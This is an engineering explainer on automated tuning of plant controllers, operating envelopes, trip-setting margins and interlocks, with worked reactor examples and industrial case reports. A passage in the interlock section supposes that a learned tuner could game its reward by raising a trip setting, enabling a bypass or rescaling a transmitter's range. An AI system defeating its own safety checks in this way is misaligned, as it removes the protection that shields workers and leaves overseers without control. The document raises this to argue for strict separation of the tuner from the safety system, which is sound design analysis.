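# Operating envelopes and interlocks for automated parameter tuning in industrial control

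## What do controller settings, operating envelopes and interlocks do in a plant?

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants run on automatic controllers, which are devices or software that read a measurement and adjust a valve, pump or heater in response. A large site has hundreds of them. Each controller has a few numerical settings that determine how strongly and how quickly it reacts, and engineers have mostly chosen these by hand or with a software package. In automated parameter tuning, a program adjusts the settings while the plant runs. Some of these programs now learn from data or from trial and error, which makes their next adjustment harder to predict, so plants put limits on them. Two of those limits, operating envelopes and interlocks, are much older than the learning programs. An operating envelope is the set of process conditions (temperature, pressure, level,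 flow, composition) within which the plant may run. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action, or forces a safe one, when a stated condition is met.

### A heated tank and its controller

In a simple heating system, cold water flows into a tank, a steam coil heats it, and warm water flows out. The outgoing water should be at 60 °C, which is the setpoint. A thermometer in the outlet pipe measures the actual temperature, and the controller subtracts this measurement from the setpoint to get the error, e. At 57 °C the error is 3 degrees, and the controller opens the steam valve further. As the water warms, the error shrinks and the controller closes the valve a little. This loop is called feedback, and it works without any information about why the water cooled.

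The commonest industrial controller computes the valve position u from three terms:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

A PID controller is named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Its gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, are the numbers that set how strongly each term reacts.

Suppose the valve is normally 40 per cent open and Kp is 5, so each degree of error opens the valve a further 5 percentage points. If the incoming water turns colder, holding the tank near 60 °C would require the valve to be about 50 per cent open. The proportional term supplies the extra 10 points only while the error is 2 degrees, so a controller with only this term lets the tank settle at about 58 °C. A larger Kp reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

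The integral term removes the remaining error by adding up the error over time. With Ki at 0.5, a 2-degree error that lasts ten minutes adds 10 points to the valve opening, and the term keeps adjusting the valve as long as any error remains. If Ki is too small, the tank may take hours to return to 60 °C. If it is too large, the sum that built up during the cold spell holds the valve open after the water has reached 60 °C, and the temperature overshoots. The overshoot is worse if the valve was already fully open, because the sum keeps growing even though the valve can't open any further. Engineers call this windup and usually cap the sum to limit it.

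The derivative term responds to the slope of the temperature reading. With Kd at 4, when the water is warming by one degree a minute, the term takes 4 points off the valve before the water reaches the setpoint, which damps the overshoot. A noisy reading has a steep slope many times a minute, and a large Kd passes that noise on to the valve, so many loops run with Kd at zero.

Setting Kp too high does the most dramatic damage, because warm water needs time to travel from the coil to the thermometer. This dead time, the delay between a control action and its first visible effect on the measurement, might be a minute on the tank. During that minute, a controller with a high Kp holds the valve wide open because the reading has not moved, and by the time it moves there is far too much heat in the water. The controller then shuts the valve and overshoots in the other direction. At a modest Kp,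 the swings die away. At a higher Kp, they continue at a constant size, and above that they grow until the valve hits its stops or something breaks. If Kp is too low, the temperature just wanders after every disturbance and comes back slowly.

### Why good gains go bad

Controller gains are chosen for the tank's condition at the time, and the PID law does not adjust them when that condition changes. As scale builds up on the coil, each point of valve opening delivers less heat and the loop becomes sluggish, so an engineer raises Kp to compensate. When a maintenance crew cleans the coil some months later, the loop immediately has too much gain. A change in production can cause a similar problem. If the flow is halved, the water takes twice as long to reach the thermometer, which doubles the dead time, and a gain that gave a crisp response may then cause growing temperature swings.

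Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) attributes the need for periodic retuning to variable raw materials, ageing equipment and changing operating conditions. Imubit's *reinforcement learning in industry*, a page by a company that sells learned controllers, adds ageing catalysts and the weather. The ordinary case for automating this work is that retuning by hand is slow. On a loop that takes several minutes to respond, trial and error can take days to find gains that are even stable.

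### The layers around the tank

The tank's temperature controller belongs to the bottom layer, called basic or regulatory control. In a modern plant it runs inside a distributed control system, a network of computers wired to the instruments. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) places PID controllers in this layer and setpoint scheduling above them. The upper, supervisory layer adjusts setpoints to suit costs and demand. For example, it might lower the tank's setpoint to 58 °C when steam is expensive. Within the bottom layer, a temperature controller often sends a setpoint to a second, faster controller that holds the steam flow. This arrangement is called a cascade, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes it as common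 in chemical plants.

When basic control fails to hold the process, an alarm alerts an operator. Designers avoid relying too heavily on the operator's response. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action, and one in a hundred as the best achievable with exceptional care. The number of alarms alone can overwhelm operators. The control system at Romania's Petromidia refinery used to produce more than 2 million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*. Emerson, which supplied the software used to reduce them, puts the new monthly figure below 50,000. The guideline Emerson cites allows each operator one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, so 50,000 a month would still require about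 a dozen operators.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) backs up the operators and has its own sensors, logic and valves. In HSE's distinction, ordinary control keeps the process within normal operating limits, while the SIS acts when the process is about to leave the wider safe operating limits. One kind of protection, a trip, moves equipment to a safe state. For example, the logic shuts off the steam when a second thermometer reads 85 °C, and the steam should normally stay off until someone resets the trip. The other kind prevents an action. For example, the steam valve will not open while the tank is empty, regardless of who or what sends the command, and the block clears automatically once the tank has filled. HSE uses "interlock" only for the second kind, but plant staff commonly use it for both.

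The last safeguards are devices with no logic, such as a relief valve that opens when pressure lifts it off its seat. Control Engineering's *How to keep process facilities safe* also includes scrubbers and flares, which handle material that has escaped from the process.

A 1999 explosion shows what can happen when a plant bypasses its layers of protection. *Safety is built in layers. Make sure they are in place* (2019), a bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a unit processing hot alumina slurry that lost electrical power while its steam supply kept up pressure. The pressure controller was in manual mode so that operators could push the slurry through before it solidified. They were also running with the high-pressure interlock bypassed, and the site had disabled relief valves because they leaked after earlier openings. A vessel ruptured and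 29 people were hurt. Each bypass had a production reason, and the staff had grown used to all of them.

AIChE also gives a rule of thumb that a safeguard should typically face a real demand less than once a year. A real demand occurs when the process reaches the condition that requires the safeguard to act. HSE therefore asks designers to take ordinary control systems into account wherever their failure would raise the rate of demands, and bad controller gains are one such failure.

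### Gains, setpoints and valves

A tuner is any system, learned or not, that changes a controller's gains or other settings while the controller keeps running the plant. In the tank example, it might lower Kp from 5 to 4.5 based on how the temperature recovered from the last disturbance, but the PID controller would still compute every valve position. Electronic Design recommends this arrangement because it lowers the risk and preserves existing safety certifications. The risk is still not small, because the tuner changes the layer that Control Engineering's *Process Safety* ranks as the most critical protection, the one that should absorb most upsets before any other layer has to act.

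A supervisor leaves the gains alone and changes the setpoint, for example from 60 °C to 58 °C. A learned controller that drives the valve directly replaces the PID law and outputs the valve position itself, such as 46 per cent open and then 47.

People often confuse choosing setpoints, tuning gains and moving valves directly, partly because reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through trial and reward, can do all three. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, treat controller tuning and direct control as separate subjects. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* puts setpoints and gains into a single list of PID parameters, which is mathematically convenient but obscures how much harder it is to spot a bad gain than a bad setpoint. An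 engineer can immediately reject a proposed setpoint of 95 °C if it lies outside the operating envelope. A bad valve position affects the measured temperature after one dead time. A bad gain may go unnoticed for days, because while the tank stays exactly at its setpoint, the error is zero and doubling Kp has no effect. The problem appears only when something disturbs the temperature, such as a slug of cold water.

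Most of the learned systems that companies have reported using on working plants choose setpoints or control actions and do not change gains. The best-documented case is a butadiene purification tower run by ENEOS Materials at Yokkaichi in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator built from plant data, then spent six months with operators reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it ran the valves on its own for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. In March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption and claimed it was the world's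 first use of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The controller has now run for more than four years. Over its first full year it coped with seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, and the companies say it cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control, though Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Rule-based limits constrained the controller throughout, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active.

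At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa has installed several learned agents on the unit that strips acid gases, again with the plant's interlocks intact. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. Imubit says that its supervisory controllers write setpoints directly into the distributed control system. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes a more cautious approach at the German chemical company Evonik, where models recommend operating conditions and operators review them before changing anything. Daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after the recommendations appeared on the operators' dashboard.

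These cases seem to conflict with Electronic Design's view that learned systems driving actuators directly are "rarely acceptable" where safety is critical. The two may be compatible, because the tower at Yokkaichi is a slow process that people had managed with a small adjustment every 15 minutes, and it has conventional protection around it.

By contrast, there is little plant evidence for learned systems that tune controller gains. In *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical equipment of any sort. Those few tended towards PID tuning or similarly small problems, most often on a set of connected tanks. Newer proposals, such as the language-model agents in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), add tuning methods but no plant record yet. In *Systematic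 Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) concluded that most applications of every kind remain in simulation. Some plants may tune loops with learned systems without reporting it, since companies have little reason to announce it and nobody has published a census of what plants run. Still, four years of successful valve moves at Yokkaichi are little evidence of whether a learned system can be trusted to set Kp.

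### Four kinds of limit

The protections around a tuner restrict different things, but people call all of them "limits." The numbers here are invented for the tank.

| Limit | What it restricts | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The condition of the process | Water between 50 and 70 °C |
| Gain range | The value of a setting | Kp between 2 and 8 |
| Bounded-change gate | How far and how fast a setting may move | Kp may change by at most 0.5 an hour |
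| Interlock | Nothing, until its condition is met; then it forces or blocks an action | At 85 °C the steam shuts off |

None of these can replace another. The envelope only defines the water's allowed range, and the PID law has no term for a maximum temperature. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* notes that a PID controller can respect such a bound only indirectly, through good tuning. So a supervisor has to keep the setpoint well inside the envelope, and an alarm or a trip has to respond to excursions.

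Keeping the gain inside its range does not guarantee that the water stays inside the envelope. If the cold feed stops while the coil is hot, the temperature will climb past 70 °C even with Kp at 5, which is within its range. The range is also valid only while the assumptions behind it hold, including the assumed dead time, which doubles if the operators halve the flow.

The gate, a fixed check on each setting that the tuner proposes, limits how fast a faulty tuner can change Kp. At half a point an hour, the tuner needs six hours to raise Kp from 5 to 8, and somebody may notice the swings growing in that time. But without a limit on the total change, the same small steps would take Kp from 2 to 12 in twenty hours, and every one of them would pass the gate. The interlock reads a thermometer and has no input for Kp, so it can act on a bad gain only after the water has reached 85 °C.

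## Where do the limits of an operating envelope come from?

Engineers find the limits by working backwards from the point where equipment fails or chemicals decompose, leaving room for slow valves, inaccurate instruments and the time people need to respond. A reactor illustrates this better than a tank of warm water, which has few hazards. The reactor's contents give off heat as they react, the reaction speeds up as they get hotter, and a jacket of cooling water holds the temperature near 175 °C. All figures for this reactor are fictional.

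| Limit | On the reactor | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 170 to 180 °C | Product quality, cost and experience |
| Alarm limit | 185 °C | The time an operator needs to respond |
| Trip setting | 191 °C | A model of how fast the temperature can rise, plus instrument delays and errors |
| Safe operating limit | 200 °C | Laboratory tests showing that the contents begin to decompose above it |
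| Physical limit | 220 °C | The vessel's design temperature |

Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes plants with a buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences, but says that in many cases harm becomes possible at the safe limit itself.

The gaps between the other limits vary a great deal. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) gives figures for a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. One compressor there normally discharges gas at 62 °C, its high-temperature alarm sounds at 80 °C, and its design limit is 120 °C. A distillation column runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, trips at 0.9 and is rated for 5.3. The column trips at about a sixth of its rating, but how safe that is depends on how quickly the pressure can climb.

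### Process safety time

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, defines process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the British engineering users' association EEMUA, adds that the system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, IEC 61511 requires designers to specify, for each safety function, a response time short enough to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time.

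Engineers disagree about when the process safety time starts. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, counts from the moment the process reaches the trip setting, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. Others count from the failure. If a reactor loses cooling at 175 °C and warms by 2 °C a minute, it takes 8 minutes to reach the trip setting of 191 °C and another 4.5 minutes to reach 200 °C. The trip can use only the last 4.5 minutes. Dearden cites a rule of thumb that a trip should finish in less than half the process safety time. An engineer who applied this rule to the full 12.5 minutes would accept a trip that took 6 minutes, although the reactor would reach 200 °C before the trip finished.

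For a first estimate, engineers divide the remaining distance by the speed:

time available = (limit − setting) / rate of rise

The limit and the setting are known, so most of the uncertainty is in the rate. Akintoye and Harrow estimated it from flows, vessel dimensions and other design data, then checked the estimate with a dynamic simulation, a model that calculates how the plant changes over time. The simulation matters because real processes seldom change at a constant rate. For example, if a reaction accelerates as it warms, the temperature will rise faster over the last few degrees than over the first few.

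In simulations of a loss of refrigerant upstream of the compressor, a blocked outlet at the top of the column, and a failed level instrument at the bottom, operators always had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for responding to a safety alarm. The alarms therefore could not count as a layer of protection, however wide the gaps between alarm and trip looked in degrees or bars. The reactor has the same problem, since its alarm gives the operator 3 minutes before the trip in the worst case.

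### Calculating a trip setting

The nuclear industry has documented this calculation in unusual detail. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), known as Regulatory Guide 1.105, endorses ISA-67.04.01, a standard from the International Society of Automation. (Nuclear engineers call a trip setting a "setpoint", a word that can also mean a controller's target.) US nuclear regulations require the setting to be chosen so that automatic action corrects the problem before the process passes its safety limit. Chemical plants do not have to follow the guide, but the same subtraction works for the chemical reactor.

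The calculation starts from the safe operating limit of 200 °C. In the worst case the engineers modelled, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The trip needs 1.5 minutes to sense the temperature, run its logic and close the feed valve, and the reactor warms by 3 °C in that time. Unreacted material in the vessel continues to produce heat after the valve closes, and the model predicts a further rise of 4 °C. The trip must therefore begin by the time the true temperature reaches 193 °C, which is the analytical limit in the nuclear guide's terms.

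The thermometer may read up to 2 °C low, so the setting has to come down by another 2 °C:

200 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 191 °C

Plants have got into trouble by leaving out the last subtraction. ISA (2000) reports that some nuclear plants had set their trips exactly at the permitted limit, with no visible allowance for error. Others had chosen settings so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried the setting off the scale and disabled the trip. In 1975, the society formed a committee to review the problem.

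The 2 °C is itself calculated. Independent random errors rarely all peak together, so engineers usually combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. A sensor error of 1.6 °C and a transmitter error of 1.2 °C give a total of 2.0 °C, where plain addition would give 2.8 °C. A known bias in one direction is added in full. There has been more disagreement about how to treat drift. In NRC's example, a transmitter may drift by 0.25 per cent of its range every six months and goes two years between calibrations. Adding the drifts for the four six-month periods gives 1 per cent, while combining them as independent errors gives 0.5 per cent. On an instrument with a 200 °C range, those are 2 °C and 1 °C.

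Under the standard, each random error estimate should cover the real error with 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence. If there is too little data for that, engineers must use a bounding estimate and document its basis. The guide has no comparable statistical test for the modelled temperature rise. NRC says only that the safety analyses should adequately bound actual plant conditions, and that their conclusions might not be valid otherwise. On the reactor, the measured error accounts for 2 °C of the margin and the modelled temperature rise for the other 7 °C.

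Suppose the real reaction releases heat twice as fast as the model predicts, so both temperature rises double. With the thermometer reading 2 °C low, the trip begins at a true temperature of 193 °C. The reactor warms by 6 °C while the valve closes and by another 8 °C afterwards, and peaks at 207 °C. Even with a perfect thermometer, it would peak at 205 °C. To keep the peak at 200 °C with the thermometer reading 2 °C low, the trip would have to be set at 184 °C, which is below the present alarm.

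Even though the trip finishes in time, the unreacted material still releases enough heat to carry the reactor past its limit. A check of the trip's speed alone would miss this, because the valve closes in 1.5 minutes and the reactor, heating at 4 °C a minute, takes 1.75 minutes to go from 193 to 200 °C.

Sometimes the limit depends even more on the model. In PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue*, Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, describes a steam system at a large British refinery. Sprays of water cool the steam to about 230 °C before it enters the refinery's existing carbon-steel pipes, which have a design temperature of 280 °C. The engineers proposed an instant trip at a steam temperature of 400 °C, which is 120 °C above the pipes' design temperature. That can work because the trip responds to the temperature of the steam, while the 280 °C limit applies to the metal wall of a pipe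 further along, which heats up later. In the simulated scenario, all the spray water fails and the trip must act before that wall reaches 280 °C. Engineers cannot tell from the trip setting alone whether the model overestimates the lag.

### What a US plant must write down

US rules leave the employer to choose the numerical limits. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) covers processes that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires written safe upper and lower limits "for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions". The employer must also evaluate the consequences of deviating from these limits, including the effects on employees' health and safety. The operating procedures must state what happens when the process leaves its operating limits and how operators can correct or avoid the deviation.

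For the reactor, a file might record an upper limit of 200 °C and note that exceeding it causes decomposition and possibly a rupture. The lower limit should have a similar entry, because if the contents get too cold, the reaction slows while the feed continues, and unreacted material builds up and can later release its heat all at once.

According to guidance from OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator that enforces the rule, a qualitative estimate can satisfy the duty to evaluate consequences. A plant can therefore record that "high temperature may cause decomposition" without simulating how quickly that would happen. If the original technical information no longer exists, the employer may reconstruct it during the hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong. A written limit may therefore come from a detailed model or from a team's best reconstruction decades after the plant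 was built, and a tuner that reads the number from a database cannot distinguish the two.

### Limits for slow damage

The reactor's trip protects against an event that unfolds in minutes. Corrosion is slower, and a plant can corrode extensively without reaching any trip setting. API RP 584, a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute, addresses this problem. It describes integrity operating windows, which are limits on the process variables that affect how fast vessels and pipes deteriorate. The institute published it in 2014 and revised it in December 2021, according to Inspectioneering.

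The practice sorts these limits by how quickly damage follows. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives typical times of hours to days for a critical limit and weeks to months for a standard one, while informational limits concern long-term damage. AIChE (2020) illustrates them with a refinery's crude-oil distillation unit. Acidic water at the top of the tower can corrode it rapidly, so pH there has a critical limit and often an alarm. More sulphur in the feed speeds up corrosion in parts hotter than about 260 °C, but staff usually have time to plan a response. Nitrogen in the feed can lead to salts that pit the metal, but it is harder to control, and engineers simply track it.

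Equipment still corrodes inside the window, but at a predictable rate, so inspectors can decide how many years a pipe can run before they measure its thickness again. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, describes a band between the normal range and the safe operating limit where the plant faces no immediate danger but may be using up its design life. Beyond that limit, operators must act at once, and engineers should assess whether the equipment is still fit for service.

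A learned supervisor could keep the process in this middle band for months. An optimiser with no corrosion limit will raise the temperature a few degrees if that reduces the energy bill, and neither the alarm nor the trip will respond. An upper limit on temperature only partly solves the problem, because the damage also depends on how long the metal stays hot and how much sulphur the feed contains.

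### Limits that depend on each other

Most plants write a separate range for each variable. Together, the ranges form a box, which is easy to read and program but is accurate only if the safe range of each variable doesn't depend on the others.

On the reactor, it does. With the cooling valve fully open, suppose the temperature settles at:

T = Tw + 100·F·x

Tw is the temperature of the cooling water, F is the feed flow in tonnes an hour, and x is the fraction of reactant in the feed. With water at 30 °C, a flow of 10 tonnes an hour and a fraction of 0.15 give 180 °C, as do 7.5 tonnes an hour and 0.20. A flow of 10 tonnes an hour and a fraction of 0.20 give 230 °C, which is above both the decomposition limit and the vessel's rating. Changing Kp cannot lower this temperature, because the valve is already fully open. An engineer who tested each maximum separately might still approve flows up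 to 10 tonnes an hour and fractions up to 0.20.

Lowering the maximum flow to 7.5 tonnes an hour makes every combination in the box acceptable, as long as the water stays at or below 30 °C. It also rules out 10 tonnes an hour at a fraction of 0.12, which would settle at a harmless 150 °C under full cooling. The accurate limit depends on all three variables together and requires that Tw + 100·F·x not exceed 180. Getting the limit right matters more with an optimiser than with a cautious operator, because a supervisor that maximises throughput will move to the corner with the highest flow and the richest feed, where the process makes the most product.

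Drug makers call their formal version of the multivariable limit a design space. FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), the US edition of the international guideline ICH Q8, defines it as the combination and interaction of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to assure quality. Under the guideline, a set of acceptable ranges, each found while the other settings stayed constant, is not a design space.

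To build an operating envelope, a company varies several settings together in planned experiments and fits an equation to the results. FDA's example has two settings in granulation, the step that turns powder into granules for tablets, and requires more than 80 per cent of the drug to dissolve. When the first setting is 46, the second may range from 0 to 1.5. When the second is 0.8, the first may range from 43 to 54. The acceptable combinations form a curved region. The company can use all of it or choose a simpler box inside it, where the first setting has a fixed range of 44 to 53 and the second a fixed range of 0 to 1.1. The box excludes some combinations that meet the requirement, such as 46 with 1.4. PharmTech's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* confirms that separate ranges exclude some workable combinations in most cases.

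A design space can also change during a batch. In the FDA's drying example, the allowed moisture follows a band that falls over several hours, so a fixed range could not describe it. Moisture above the band leads to excess impurities, and moisture below it makes the particles crumble.

Borrowing the design-space idea for safety limits requires care. The pharmaceutical boundary protects product quality, and a company can test a bad batch and discard it. An equation from ordinary regression predicts the average result, so a batch made exactly on the 80 per cent line has roughly an even chance of falling short. Those odds would be unacceptable for a limit meant to keep a reactor from rupturing. FDA also doesn't require companies to find the point at which the process fails, so the edge of a design space may be close to that point or far from it.

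### How limits go stale

The reactor's 220 °C rating is based on the strength of its metal and the design code, not on a prediction of how the process will behave. It stays valid while the metal is sound. Corrosion can lower it, as can connecting a part with a lower rating, because the weakest part sets the limit. Gould's steam system, for example, connected new alloy pipes designed for 480 °C to old pipes designed for 280 °C.

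The trip setting and the process safety time depend on a dynamic model, so a richer feed or a more active catalyst can make them wrong even if the equipment has not deteriorated. AIChE reports that many refinery units now run at higher throughputs than their designers intended, often on significantly different feeds. It advises reviewing the integrity windows after every major maintenance shutdown, when inspectors can see damage that the limits failed to prevent. Design spaces can also become invalid when production moves to larger equipment. FDA suggests defining them with quantities that carry over between sizes, such as the shear on the material instead of stirrer speed.

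Equipment delays also grow as valves stick and deposits coat the sensors. Dearden calculates that the half-the-time rule allows for a trip that slows by about 7 per cent a year, compounded over ten years. He considers that rate disconcertingly high and would expect about 2 per cent on clean duties. If the reactor's trip slowed from 1.5 to 3 minutes, the temperature would rise by 6 °C before the valve closed and then peak at 203 °C, even if the heat release matched the model.

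The US rule requires employers to revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, certify the operating procedures every year and review deliberate changes before they make them. A valve that starts to stick doesn't trigger a change review, so the fault may go unnoticed until a test or the next scheduled review.

A tuner can also invalidate an assumption behind a trip. The steam system has a second trip at 280 °C, with a timer that gives the ordinary controller time to add spray water and bring the steam back to 230 °C. PTQ explains that the engineers choose a delay short enough for the trip to work even if the controller does nothing, so a badly tuned controller should not endanger the pipes. But if a tuner lowers the gain and the recovery takes longer than the timer allows, the trip will shut off steam that the refinery needs, which could cause a cascade of further shutdowns.

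## How does an interlock work, and what can it not do for a learned tuner?

Pressure in the fictional reactor is normally 6 bar, the vessel's rating is 12 bar, and an interlock shuts off the feed at 9 bar. A transmitter on the vessel turns the pressure into an electric current, from 4 milliamps at 0 bar to 20 milliamps at 16 bar. A logic solver, a computer built for safety duty, compares that current with 13 milliamps, the value for 9 bar. While the current is lower, the logic solver powers a small solenoid valve that keeps compressed air on the feed valve, and the air holds the feed valve open against a spring. At 13 milliamps the logic solver cuts the power, the air escapes, and the spring closes the feed valve.

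Because the interlock acts by removing power, a blackout or a burst air hose also shuts off the feed. Engineers call this fail-safe design. It doesn't suit every device, since an emergency cooling pump needs power to run. For circuits that must switch something on, IEC (2003), the first edition of the IEC 61511 standard, requires a way to check the wiring and the power supply, such as a small continuous current that stops if a wire breaks.

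Some faults still leave the reactor unprotected. The feed valve can stick open, or solids can plug the short pipe to the transmitter and trap an old pressure of 6 bar in it. A broken transmitter cable is easier to detect because it sends no current, but somebody has to program a response. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis, says he has often found finished systems whose designers counted on detecting bad signals when they calculated reliability, although the logic solver's program ignored those signals.

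### Trips, permissives and resets

The high-pressure interlock is a trip. The reactor also has a blocking interlock, called a permissive, that prevents the feed valve from opening unless cooling water is flowing. The two kinds can conflict. Kenexis gives the example of a trip that stops a pump when its flow is too low. A stopped pump has no flow, so the trip also prevents anyone from starting it. Designers add a start-up bypass that briefly suspends the trip and then restores it automatically.

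The IEC requires a safety system to keep the process in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the design specification provides otherwise. Without this latch, the feed valve would reopen as soon as the pressure fell below 9 bar, and the reactor could go through the same upset repeatedly. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built latches into a simulated acetone plant for testing language-model agents. One interlock acts when the reactor reaches 4.00 bar and can be reset only after the pressure has dropped below 3.80 bar, so small fluctuations around the limit cannot switch it on and off.

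That interlock stops the heating and opens the vents, but leaves the feed running. The simulated reaction absorbs heat, so the cold feed helps keep the temperature down. A second interlock cuts the feed to 40 per cent and stops the plant at 4.35 bar. Both were designed for a benchmark rather than taken from a formal hazard study, but they show why engineers have to work out the safe action for each process.

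### How many sensors must agree?

A single transmitter can miss a real high pressure or report a false one, so plants often install several and have the logic solver combine their signals by voting. In one-of-two voting, either transmitter can trip the reactor, while two-of-three voting requires at least two transmitters to signal high pressure.

Suppose each transmitter has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck at a normal reading when the pressure rises, and the transmitters fail independently.

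| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real high pressure | Effect of one false high reading |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 1% | Trips the reactor |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | Trips the reactor |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | No trip |

One-of-two voting is slightly better than two-of-three at catching real events, but either of its two transmitters can cause a false trip on its own. Two-of-three avoids most false trips but needs a third transmitter.

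It is optimistic to assume that the transmitters fail independently. The same sticky material can plug all three pipes, or one technician can make the same calibration mistake three times. If a tenth of the failures disable every transmitter at once, two-of-three voting misses a real event about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times the figure in the table, and one-of-two voting is hardly any better. Extra transmitters also don't help when a feed valve seizes, so some plants put two shutoff valves in series.

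### Why the safety system is separate

IEC 61511 lets a plant exempt its ordinary control system from the standard's requirements if that system is separate enough from the safety system for the safety functions to survive a control failure. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists the reasons for separating them. Separation reduces the number of faults that can disable both systems, improves security, and makes the safety system easier to validate, with less analysis. It also leaves engineers free to change the control system, which they do far more often than they change the safety system.

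A tuner makes this last reason much stronger. Marszal says a plant using one combined system would need formal approval for every setpoint change, which would generally make it unrunnable. A tuner that adjusted Kp every hour would need up to 8,760 approvals a year.

By 2017, according to the 61508 Association, plants were increasingly choosing integrated designs over complete physical separation. In these designs, control and safety have separate logic solvers but share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. Designs that run both functions in one logic solver were still rare. The association warns that security risks grow with integration. If a tuner runs on a shared workstation with an engineer's password, only the access settings keep it out of the safety logic.

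A learned tuner must have no access to the interlock's trip settings or bypasses. Suppose a tuner's score falls whenever the reactor trips. It could raise the score by controlling the pressure better, but also by moving the trip setting from 9 to 11 bar or switching on a bypass. It could find these workarounds by trial and error, without any notion of cheating.

Blocking access to the trip setting is not enough, because software could also move the trip point by changing the transmitter's range. If the range changed from 0–16 bar to 0–20 bar, the logic solver would still trip at 13 milliamps, but that current would now mean 11.25 bar instead of 9. IEC therefore requires write protection on smart sensors against inadvertent remote changes, unless a safety review allows otherwise. It also requires keys or passwords on bypass switches. Bypasses and resets are the two commands that control systems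 routinely send to safety systems, according to Kenexis, and an accidental bypass counts as a dangerous failure.

Resets should have the same restriction as bypasses, because a tuner that could clear a latch could restart the reactor before anyone knew why it had tripped. Vyas and Mercangöz allow slightly more. Once the readings are back in range, their agents may ask to reset interlocks that have not stopped the plant, but they cannot change trip thresholds, bypass the protection or alter the gains of the ordinary controllers.

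### Integrity levels and the demand rate

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a measure of how reliably a safety function must work. It applies to the whole chain, from the transmitter to the valve. At SIL 1, the function may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times that it is needed. Each level up is ten times stricter, so the range for SIL 2 is 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The highest level is SIL 4, which the IEC advises process plants to avoid needing.

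Most of the time an interlock does nothing, so a seized valve can go unnoticed until the next test. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals between tests, and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the chance that the interlock has already failed at a time t after a test is about λt. It starts at zero, rises steadily to λT just before the next test, and averages half of that:

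average failure probability on demand ≈ λT / 2

With 2 failures per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (a year), the average probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, just inside SIL 2. This assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs take no time.

The test interval matters as much as the hardware. Marszal describes a refinery whose consultants had assumed a full test of certain valves every six months, although the plant shut down only once every four years. A four-year interval would raise the reactor interlock's probability of failure on demand to 0.035, which is only SIL 1. The refinery could justify the longer interval because it happened to have double valves.

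To find how often an accident will occur, engineers multiply the failure probability by the demand rate. If upsets push the reactor to 9 bar once in ten years, the hazard rate is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.0009 a year. Now suppose a tuner chooses gains that let the pressure run closer to the limit, and upsets that the controller used to absorb now push it to 9 bar once a year. The hazard rate rises tenfold, to 0.0088 a year, even though the interlock has not changed and would still pass every test and keep its SIL 2 rating.

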